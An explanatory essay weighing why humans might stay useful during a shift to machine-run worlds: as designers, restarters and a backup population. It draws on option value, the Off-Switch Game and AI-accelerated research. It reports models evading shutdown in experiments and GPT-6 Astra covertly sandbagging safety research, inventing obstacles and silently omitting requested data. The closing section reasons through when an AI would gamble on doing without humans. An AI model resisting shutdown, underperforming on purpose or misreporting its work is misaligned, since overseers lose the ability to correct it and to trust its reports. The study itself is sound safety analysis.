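# Instrumental reasons to keep humans in the loop during the transition to machine-run worlds

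## The question, its origins and its terms

Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that the best futures would be engineered worlds, whose inhabitants and conditions are designed rather than left to natural selection and chance. Others expect machine-run worlds, civilisations in which AI systems and robots carry out production, upkeep and most decisions. Humans would seem to have little to do in either, but a few people have argued that they would remain useful for a time, to design the new world with care, restart it after a breakdown, and stand in reserve in case the machines fail altogether. Philosophers call these reasons instrumental, because they are reasons to keep something for the sake of a further goal. A final reason is a reason to keep something for its own sake, and most people who want humanity to continue probably have final reasons in mind. The instrumental reasons are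 interesting mainly because they might persuade someone who has no final ones.

A very short version of the argument appeared in 2011, in the comments under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. The post proposed spending money to convince AI researchers to take safety seriously. One commenter objected to the word "safety", saying it quietly assumes that a future in which humans stay dominant is good and any other future is bad. The commenter thought it would be better to argue about what humans have that is valuable and how to pass it on. Another commenter agreed, and added that surely all the best possible futures are engineered, with life as a "meat brained human" mostly a distant memory.

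The qualification was that humans have to stay around until they can engineer that world carefully, because if they don't do it, nobody will. The exchange closed with the remark that "all the parties concerned" have good instrumental reasons to go along with this, and that humans may also be useful "for a while" for rebooting the system after a major setback, since they have booted things up once already and other backup systems will probably have had less testing.

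The argument takes up only a few sentences in a thread mostly about something else, and nobody there pursued it. It makes several claims that can be true or false separately. One is that good design needs people, at least for now. Another is that people could repeat what they did once. They would be starting from a different point, though, so the precedent is weaker than it sounds. A third compares people with rival backups, and the commenter only guessed which had the better record.

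Another participant in the same thread gave the design claim more support, arguing that everything we know about value is encoded in the present state of humanity. In their view, a future that loses that knowledge, or in which the knowledge has no power, might turn out to be anything, and working out what should replace us takes time. This argument relies on what economists call option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open while knowledge improves. It does not require humans to remain in the end, and the same commenter was willing to accept a best possible future without them.

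### Earlier and parallel versions

The idea that machines would need people is much older than computers. The English novelist Samuel Butler argued in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines would depend on people to help them reproduce. He expected machines to treat us about as well as we treat horses and dogs.

A clearer precursor of the claim about backups is a talk by the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* Vinge still thought the most likely outcome of the next few decades was a singularity, a change driven by self-improving AI and so profound that nobody can see past it. But he was not convinced that the AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human intelligences can function "without massive connectivity". In the discussion afterwards,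 a questioner asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to want us around, and Vinge answered "about four hours".

The answer is more or less a joke, and no calculation supports it. But it does concede that an instrumental reason protects people only from a party that has noticed the reason and has time to act on it.

The remark about connectivity is the more substantial part because it names a mechanism. If a failure spreads through networks, or knocks them out, minds that run without networks may survive it. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables several supposedly separate backups at once, and a backup that fails together with the thing it backs up is useless. Vinge applied the same reasoning to humanity in the rest of the talk. He said that people are running a single experiment on a single planet, so the best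 hope for long-term survival lies in self-sufficient settlements off the Earth. He thought the most probable future without a singularity was a long cycle of catastrophes and recoveries, whose heroes would be archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" recovering lost tools. He therefore seems to have pictured recovery as a job for people who had something to salvage.

A commenter in the 2011 LessWrong thread *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* argued that being alike is usually an advantage for machines because it simplifies mass production and support. The main exception the commenter gave, resistance to pathogens, is close to the point about common causes.

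In an interview for the economist James Miller's book on the singularity, Vinge also gave two reasons for keeping humans. One was that life resembles "subroutine threaded code", and that getting rid of all the dependencies is very hard. Threaded code consists almost entirely of calls to shared routines, so deleting one routine may break a distant part of the program that nobody remembered was using it. The other reason was that if all the machines went away, people would build up to a singularity again, because it is in our nature.

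Dependence and recovery are separate reasons to keep humans in the loop. Dependence is a reason even without a catastrophe, and it weakens as machines take over more tasks, though anyone removing the people would need to be sure they had found every dependency. Butler's point about reproduction is an argument from dependence. Recovery matters only after something has gone badly wrong, but it could still matter long after the last everyday dependency has disappeared. Vinge's evidence for recovery was rather thin, because we can infer little from people's disposition to build things about whether the survivors of a collapse could do so, or how many centuries they would take.

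In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala, who was drafting a survey of responses to AI risk, looked for more arguments of this type. He had a category for them, "They Will Need Us", but very little to put in it besides Butler. He distinguished them from the familiar economic argument that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them. He wanted arguments that destroying people would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable.

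Most of the suggestions that turned up do not meet that standard. One was that superintelligent machines would preserve humans as objects of study, because the history of how one intelligent species arose would help them predict what aliens might be like. Sceptics answered that a single generation ought to supply more than enough data, and that simulations could supply the rest. Being studied would not guarantee anyone a long or pleasant life either. A civilisation with the resources of the solar system would need only a small share of them to store scans and blueprints of much of humanity. That reply to the study argument looks right to methodical and careless planners alike, since a record can stand in for a living specimen. It is weaker against the case for keeping humans as a backup, because reading a stored scan takes working machines, and a total failure would leave none.

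A similar proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, is that a superintelligent AI might keep a small caretaker population of humans as a backup. A reader of *living with agi how to avoid extinction* wondered whether sealed, highly redundant machines would do that job better.

### A case for replacement, and what it leaves standing

A good test of how far these reasons reach is whether they apply even for someone who thinks humanity ought to give way to artificial minds. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued for that conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017), starting from two assumptions. The first is that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. The second is that they will find it comparatively easy to leave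 out our evolved defects, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

Shiller adds a moral principle to these. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we ought to make it, even when the choice changes which beings come to exist. Shiller defends this by appealing to a principle most people already accept, that it would be wrong to make future lives much worse for a small gain now, even though the people who suffer might owe their existence to our choice. But if our choices determine who will exist, they make no particular future person worse off. Our objection must therefore be to choosing a lower overall level of well-being over a higher one, and a rule against doing that is hard to distinguish from a rule in favour of choosing the higher level.

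Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and human bodies use a lot of them. Shiller concludes that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives, and which use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and give the resources to them. This would not involve force or suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller does not say whether replacement is a strict duty or only the decent thing to do, and grants that sceptics may read the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

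Even if we accept all of it, the thesis applies only once the better creatures are possible. Until then, somebody has to work out how to make them, and Shiller assumes that people will do that work. The further assumption that they will manage to leave out our vices is a prediction about human competence. Anyone less sure of that than Shiller has a reason to keep the designers at work, and to put off the irreversible step until they have shown they can leave those vices out.

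The stakes also rise with the length of the future. In a note, Shiller says that the case for replacement grows stronger if it could begin a perpetual utopia, because every later generation would benefit. By the same reasoning, a breakdown from which the artificial population could not recover would deprive all those generations of good lives. A human reserve that made such a loss less likely might justify the food and land it used, even to someone who valued human lives no more than any similar lives. Whether a reserve would have this effect is an empirical question that Shiller's argument does not settle.

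Shiller leaves room for a few humans on other grounds. If humans add to the diversity of the world, he writes, then a token number in small communities would be enough. This is a final reason, and it requires far fewer people than the instrumental ones do. A village or two would satisfy someone who wanted the species to go on existing, but would be little help in restarting a continental power grid.

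### Three jobs and three interested parties

The LessWrong comments conflate jobs that need different people at different times. A designer decides what the engineered world should contain and checks that it works as intended, mostly before and during the handover. A restarter responds to a setback, meaning an event that stops all or much of a machine-run world, by bringing the system back into operation while most of its parts still exist. Restarters need to know the equipment and be able to reach it quickly. A backup population, kept in case the machines cannot recover by themselves, has the hardest job. At worst it would have to rebuild, which means recreating an industrial civilisation after most of the working parts are gone.

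"Rebooting" could mean either restarting or rebuilding. Engineers who bring a grid back after a blackout show that people can restart a system, but not that they can rebuild one from ruins. How people compare with an automated backup also depends on which meaning is intended. Such a backup (stored data, spare machines and recovery software that restore a system without people) might be excellent at restarting but useless once the factories that make its spare parts are gone.

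People are "in the loop" when a process cannot go on without their judgement or action, or when they can stop or repair it. Designers are in the loop every day, while a backup population might be outside it for centuries.

It also matters whose reasons these are. The phrase "all the parties concerned" covers at least the people themselves, the planners of an engineered world, and the machines. For people, the instrumental reasons are an extra argument for something most of them already want. For a planner who shares Shiller's values, they bear on how long to wait before letting humanity dwindle and how many people to keep in the meantime.

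An AI's reasons to keep humans depend on what it can do without them. A self-sufficient AI has enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. An AI short of that point would destroy itself by destroying humans, so it has a reason to keep them alive if it has goals that its own destruction would frustrate and enough foresight to see the connection. Past that point only the recovery reason remains, and it is weaker than Vinge made it sound. People who built up to a second singularity would have no particular reason to build the same machines, or machines with the same goals, so keeping humans as a backup might benefit a different AI instead of the one that kept them.

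### Alive, skilled or in charge

"Keep the humans" can mean that people stay alive, that they stay skilled, or that they stay in charge, and writers on the subject readily switch between these meanings. Butler's domesticated humans are alive and useful, but their owners make the decisions. A commenter under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* foresaw people living on in an automated economy as a "parasitic organic layer on top of the machine world". These people would be alive but functionally redundant, and nobody could call on them to repair anything.

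A society can easily lose skills without anyone deciding to give them up. Much of what engineers and technicians know is tacit knowledge, know-how that they use in their work but have never written down, and it is lost when they stop practising. People whose great-grandparents ran the power stations could serve as a backup only if they could relearn the work in time.

Giving humans authority is a further step, and some of these jobs justify it more than others. Designers need some authority, because otherwise they can only make suggestions. Restarters need access to the equipment and permission to act in an emergency, which is much less than general control. A backup population needs no say over the machines while they are working. An AI could follow Vinge's advice by keeping several million well-trained people on a separate continent and teaching their children metallurgy, without ever consulting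 them about what they wanted.

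## Why people may be needed to design the future carefully

In 2011 a commenter wrote that humans must engineer the new world themselves, because otherwise nobody would. This condenses a longer argument. Some choices about a new world would be permanent, such as which minds to create and who may change the rules afterwards. People's understanding of what is good has improved over the centuries and may well continue to improve. A choice that leaves room for correction therefore has option value. To show that humans in particular are needed, the argument must also assume that they would do the learning and correcting, and the events of 2026 have cast considerable doubt on that assumption.

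### The value of not deciding yet

Economists worked out the middle step of this argument in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a natural area that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. Their paper and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* both showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

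Suppose planners can adopt a permanent design for society today or wait one period. Adopting it today brings a benefit of 1 in the first period. In the second period, the design is worth either +10, with probability 0.6, or −10, with probability 0.4, and the planners will know which by then. Adopting today is worth 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 on average.

If the planners wait, they will learn enough to adopt the design only when it is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If they expected to learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 2, and they would be right to go ahead. The difference of 4 is the option value, so going ahead now makes sense only if the early benefit is more than 4.

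The case for waiting depends on the design being permanent. If the planners could scrap it without penalty at the end of the first period, adopting it today would be worth 7 and waiting would be a mistake. The case depends just as much on someone learning more and having the power to act on it. If the planners expect later generations to be no wiser, or to have no say, waiting has no option value.

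The planners in the example can also wait safely, which real planners may not be able to do. If a rival group can impose its own permanent design in the meantime, waiting can also remove options.

### The price of delay

Someone who expects the engineered world to be enormous might think any delay is a disaster. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses about a hundred trillion potential lives. This is his most conservative estimate, which assumes that everyone is a biological human.

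Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than about speed, because an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of our prospects) would destroy nearly all of the future, while delay would lose only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years (one per cent of a billion years). By the same reckoning, a century spent on careful design is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in ten million.

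This result is strong for anyone who adds up value across the whole future, including a planner who agrees with Shiller that humanity should eventually give way to better minds. It is much weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because many of them would die while the future was still being designed. Bostrom acknowledged that such a person has more reason to hurry.

The comparison also depends on waiting lowering the risk, and waiting might raise it. Suppose that each year before the new world begins carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe such as war or engineered disease. Taking ten extra years would then add about one percentage point of risk, so the extra care would have to reduce the risk of a bad design by more than that. Nearly all the harm from delay comes from the danger of the waiting period, and the lost galaxies hardly matter.

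### A long reflection

The most ambitious version of waiting is the long reflection, an idea that the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take a long time to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then build it. Putting safety first is meant to deal with the dangers of the waiting period.

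The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 post, *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*. Hanson argued that stopping everyone everywhere from making irreversible changes would require very strong central control. Whoever held it might never give it up, so the reflection could itself become the permanent outcome it was supposed to postpone. MacAskill acknowledged a version of this problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He called it the lock-in paradox, because a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else. He also treated the long reflection more as an ideal to approximate than as a likely event.

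Much of what we know about good and bad societies comes from having lived in them, so a world that forbade large experiments while it debated its future would also lose some of its best evidence. A few centuries of discussion might not make up for that, and nothing guarantees that the participants would agree in the end.

Hanson's objection seems to weaken the case for a worldwide freeze, but preserving option value only requires that particular decisions stay reversible and that somebody remains able to reverse them. In a machine-run world, this depends partly on whether the machines would tolerate having decisions reversed.

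### Why a machine might ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason of its own to leave a human able to stop it. The model has one human and one robot, and the robot moves first. It can carry out a plan without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or press the off switch.

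The plan is worth some amount U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's only goal is to maximize value for the human, but it does not know U, only the probability of each possible value. The human knows whether U is positive or negative.

A robot that decides alone can get the average value of acting, E[U], or the 0 from switching off, whichever is larger. If it waits, a rational human will let the plan proceed only when U is positive, and the average result is E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting therefore gains

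E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This value can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might turn out well or badly. It is the same quantity as the option value in the two-period example (6 − 2 = 4), except that the information comes from the human's answer instead of the passage of time.

Suppose the value of an action, U, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and so vetoes the action whenever U is negative, has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The veto therefore adds 6.

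People make mistakes, which stop some good plans and let some bad ones proceed. If the human is wrong at a rate e, deferring is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than the 1 from acting alone as long as e is below 6/13, about 46%, so even a human who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is worth consulting.

Deferring to a human helps less when the robot is more confident. If the chance of the good outcome is 0.99, acting alone is worth 9.7, and deferring to a human who never errs raises this only to 9.9. If the human errs more than about 2% of the time, the robot does better acting alone.

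Let G be the possible gain multiplied by its probability, and L the possible loss multiplied by its probability. In general, deferring to a human is worthwhile as long as the human's error rate, e, is below the smaller of G and L, divided by G + L. If the gain and the loss are the same size and the plan is probably good, a human check is worthwhile only while the human's error rate is lower than the share of the machine's plans that are bad.

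| Chance the plan is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Best the robot can do alone | With a perfect human veto | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +10 | −20 | 1 (act) | 7 | 46% |
| 0.99 | +10 | −20 | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.99 | +10 | −20,000 | 0 (switch off) | 9.9 | 4.7% |

The last row covers very large losses because designing a civilisation involves them. Higher stakes do not always strengthen the case for asking a person. When a bad outcome is a thousand times worse, the robot does best to abandon the plan unless the human errs less than about one time in twenty-one, because a less reliable overseer is no help with a decision of that size.

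These calculations use the same error rate for every decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which is more favorable to the human. That assumption may suit everyday choices better than the design of new minds, where the stakes are highest and the consequences are hardest to judge. Their example of an unfit overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. The car has a clear job and the child cannot judge how well it does that job, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

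Designers can't solve this problem by making the machine extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Objections to the model

The theorem depends on a robot that already aims at the human's good and is unsure only what that good consists of. Building such a machine is a large part of the problem. The game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine infers from human behaviour what it should pursue. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human values removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Because the off-switch approach requires all the machine's beliefs about value to be sound, Carey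 would prefer systems whose obedience depends on only one small, verified component being right.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. The theorem holds for an agent that maximises expected utility, but an agent that weighs risk differently may find even free information unattractive.

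The most serious problem in designing a whole world is probably what the human doesn't know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch model to machines with private information. In this version, a machine can do better by avoiding shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, because the human may have worse evidence. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system will follow shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the system knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. A machine that had spent years on a design would know a great deal that its overseers did not, and they would sometimes stop it for bad reasons.

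Other work has made the game more general but has not fixed these problems. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot has and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changes the game so that the robot learns from the human's signals, and allows for limits on human reasoning.

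The machine's incentive to defer also shrinks as it learns what people want. In the worked example, the veto was worth 6 when the robot gave the plan a 70% chance and only 0.2 when it gave it 99%. A machine that has studied people for long enough may have little left to learn from their objections, which writers on AI safety call the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a related limit. In their game, the off switch is the only source of information about what the human wants, and a machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

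In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks that pessimists have overstated the problem. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it on command because the command changes what the dog prefers. Similarly, an urgent human request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be catastrophic, and a machine that cares at all about human preferences should take that evidence seriously. Anyone who expects otherwise must assume that the machine is badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it, and Thorstad asks them to defend that assumption.

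Experiments so far don't settle the matter. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to comply, o3 still evaded it 2% of the time, GPT-5 never did, and Grok 4 did 72% of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. These were older systems doing a trivial task, and Thorstad points out that solving a few more problems would have done no serious harm.

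Some engineers would rather not rely on a machine trying to learn what people want. One method trains systems to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by resisting shutdown. Thorstad objects that this can make them perform worse. In a small grid game where pressing a button extends play and lets the player collect more coins, a system trained this way presses it only some of the time, no matter how many coins it could collect. People who want to keep a veto over machines may have to accept machines that perform less well.

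### Who does the designing now

In the Off-Switch Game, a machine proposes a finished plan and the human approves or rejects it. Under the 2011 claim, people would have a much larger role, engineering the new world themselves. People can contribute by building a design, checking what others have built, or being the source of the goals the design should serve. These contributions may end at different times, and AI research is the best place to study them because it already involves designing artificial minds.

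People's role as builders is shrinking fastest. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's AI agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

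At least until recently, people still supplied the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports what the same study found about who came up with them. Researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea.

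Two months later, some researchers said they had worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

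AI seems to contribute more at Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI risks, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Human researchers were still in control, and most of the acceleration came from their using AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

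In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress implies that people are doing a surprisingly small part of the work. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, because testing ideas also takes computing power. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must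 speed up by roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Keeping up the pace takes more still as the easy discoveries run out, and Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelvefold. Cotra says the model behind the estimate is very simple, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Machines do best where somebody can quickly tell whether they have succeeded. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton team tested AI agents on work where success is harder to judge quickly. The team took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources to answer them. The original researchers then reviewed both sets of results and rejected them.

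The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. They responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. Two cases are a small sample, and reviewers who know that a machine wrote a paper may judge it harshly, especially when it competes with their own. Still, what a good world would contain is clearly an open-ended question, and no experiment will show within six days whether an answer is right.

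People are therefore still useful as builders when a task requires judgement about what is worth trying. But this is a weak basis for a long-term argument, because the success rates changed so much between March and October.

### Checking work that looks finished

People can still check the work when machines do the building. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this division of labour at OpenAI, where agents write code and run experiments while people set priorities, assess results and decide what to release. Checking is slow, however. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often hand over work that looks finished but contains mistakes and needs substantial correction.

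Honest mistakes are easier to catch than deliberate ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project on AI sabotage made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

To test the suspicion, the company built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

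Most of the gap remained when OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases where Astra decided in its written reasoning to hold back. The gap shrank to 0.75 percentage points only when OpenAI excluded every case where that reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. In one everyday case, a researcher asked for a data export that included a grading model's reasoning, and Astra left the reasoning out without saying so.

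OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and thinks over-caution is the most likely explanation. Much safety research does look alarming from outside, because it involves tasks such as training a model to evade its monitors. In commentary the blogger thezvi collected in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. That seems right, and the motive makes little difference to oversight. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and people caught it because they happened to be frustrated.

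The Off-Switch Game assumes that the robot does exactly what it announces, which rules out this kind of failure. If the robot's actions can differ from its announced plan, the human is approving only a description. The human then lets bad plans through more often than they block good ones, so a single error rate no longer describes the checker. In the first worked example, a human who never stops a good plan but misses nine in ten bad ones raises the expected value from 1 to 1.6, whereas a perfect checker would raise it to 7. People may do better if other machines help them check, provided that those machines don't share the same fault.

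When a stronger model does more of the work on its successor, the successor arrives sooner. Rodriguez observes that each round therefore leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

### When to hand the work over

Some of the people working to automate AI research do not think it would be safe to hand it over fully yet. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has said that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely and that development should depend on maintaining human control, as Help Net Security reported. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier said he would not let the company's models "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. Pachocki expects whole research laboratories to run inside data centres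 one day, with people still in charge and setting the goals. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, said that a surprise like the Astra findings shows developers have no idea what is going on inside their models, and that it is "time to back off" (quoted by thezvi). Others read the episode as an ordinary side effect of training models to avoid misuse. On either reading, the developers failed to predict how the model would behave on the work that matters most, which is a reason not to hand over safety research now.

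Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) that one can trust a piece of research either because one has examined the result or because one has good reason to trust the process that produced it. Examining results works fairly well for experiments but much less well for conceptual questions. Anyone who wants to hand conceptual work to a machine therefore needs strong evidence about the machine itself, such as how it behaves when it has no reason to expect a check. Most of the work of designing a good future is conceptual, so by this reasoning it should be among the last tasks handed to machines.

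The case for moving sooner is that human reviewers are slow and fallible. The Off-Switch Game shows that a human veto does harm once people err too often, and if the interim is dangerous, each year of human review adds to the danger. But these are reasons to hand over once machines have been shown to be more reliable than their reviewers, and someone has to test this. A machine's confidence in its own plan is not enough, since an overconfident machine would stop deferring when it should still defer. Reviewers would also have to stay in practice long enough to make the comparison fair.

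A machine that needed no one to build or check it would still need to get its goals from somewhere. People's claim to supply those goals doesn't depend on how clever they are, because the value U in the Off-Switch Game is value to the human. A planner like Shiller, who counts all good lives alike, would not accept that the goals must remain human ones, but would still need a source of evidence about what makes a life good.

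Machines could perhaps learn what people want and store it for a very long time, but this would preserve people's views as they were when recorded, including any mistakes. The reason for waiting to design the future was that people might come to know better. A machine could try to predict how their views would have changed, but only people who were still around to change their minds could show whether the prediction was right.

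## What machines still depend on people for

A machine that had learned everything people could teach it about a good future would still need electricity, replacements for worn-out chips, and cooling for the buildings that house them. People do much of the work of providing these, so Butler's argument from dependence holds until machines can take over that physical work.

### From the power station to the mine

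Control software already does much of the second-by-second balancing of supply and demand on a modern grid, but people still run the power stations, repair the lines and replace worn parts. Other people have to make those parts, as the research group AI Impacts points out. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre also needs pumps, fans and often a water supply. Sensors and software regulate the cooling, and software can move work away from a faulty server in moments, but people have to replace seized pumps and faulty hardware.

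Good maintenance only delays the need for new chips. AI Impacts puts the lifespan of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) at about five to seven years. If the chips in a data centre were evenly spread in age, between a seventh and a fifth of them would wear out each year. Machines that could keep the power on but could not make chips would lose half their computing capacity in roughly three years.

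In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes the main steps in making a replacement chip. Miners extract quartz pure enough for semiconductors, one set of factories turns it into silicon wafers, and another etches circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print the pattern. Other factories, with their own suppliers, make those machines. According to AI Impacts, each step has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, and much of their knowledge is tacit. Engineers learn it through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

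Cotra discussed this work with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee, who said he did not know the industry well, guessed that machines already do most routine jobs in chip factories and that people fix the equipment and supply rare expertise. Cotra wanted someone to find out how much of the physical work robots now do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that most AI firms rely on for their chips.

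Published robot counts are too broad to settle that. China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 industrial robots in 2025, more than any other industry there, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), but chip factories are only part of that industry.

Factories worldwide had about 5 million robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. The federation expects another 655,000 to be installed in 2026. Most of these robots are arms that stand in one place and repeat a task, and they need someone or something to bring them parts.

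Mining and transport are harder to automate completely because the work is spread out. If a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, Lee said, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't. Robots move a growing share of goods. IFR (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. But Lee expects people to keep unloading self-driving trucks for some time.

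### If everyone vanished now

AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed all humans today would probably doom itself too. It was responding to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. Without people to run the power stations, the electricity would fail, and an AI that somehow kept it on would still run out of chips.

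A very capable AI could not be confident of running a whole supply chain until it had tried, even if it hoped to work out how to do the jobs that people now do. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on untested skills. Better robots would reduce this risk but not remove it, because skilled work takes practice as well as physical ability. Most people have hands that can do anything a machinist's hands can do, but they still need years to become machinists.

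An AI could practise the work it depends on people for before trying to do without them. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because it is much easier to see that a machine is running a chip factory than to see that it is lying about its goals. That is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because some people want machines to run chip factories, and an AI could learn the work openly at its owners' request.

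Whether the gamble looks foolish also depends on how safe it is to wait. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 60% chance of managing without people today, and would be certain to manage after ten more years of practice. It does better to wait if it is more than 60% sure that nobody will shut it down or replace it before then. An AI that expected its owners to replace it next year might take the gamble. AI Impacts also grants that an AI without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, though such an AI would have less reason to kill anyone.

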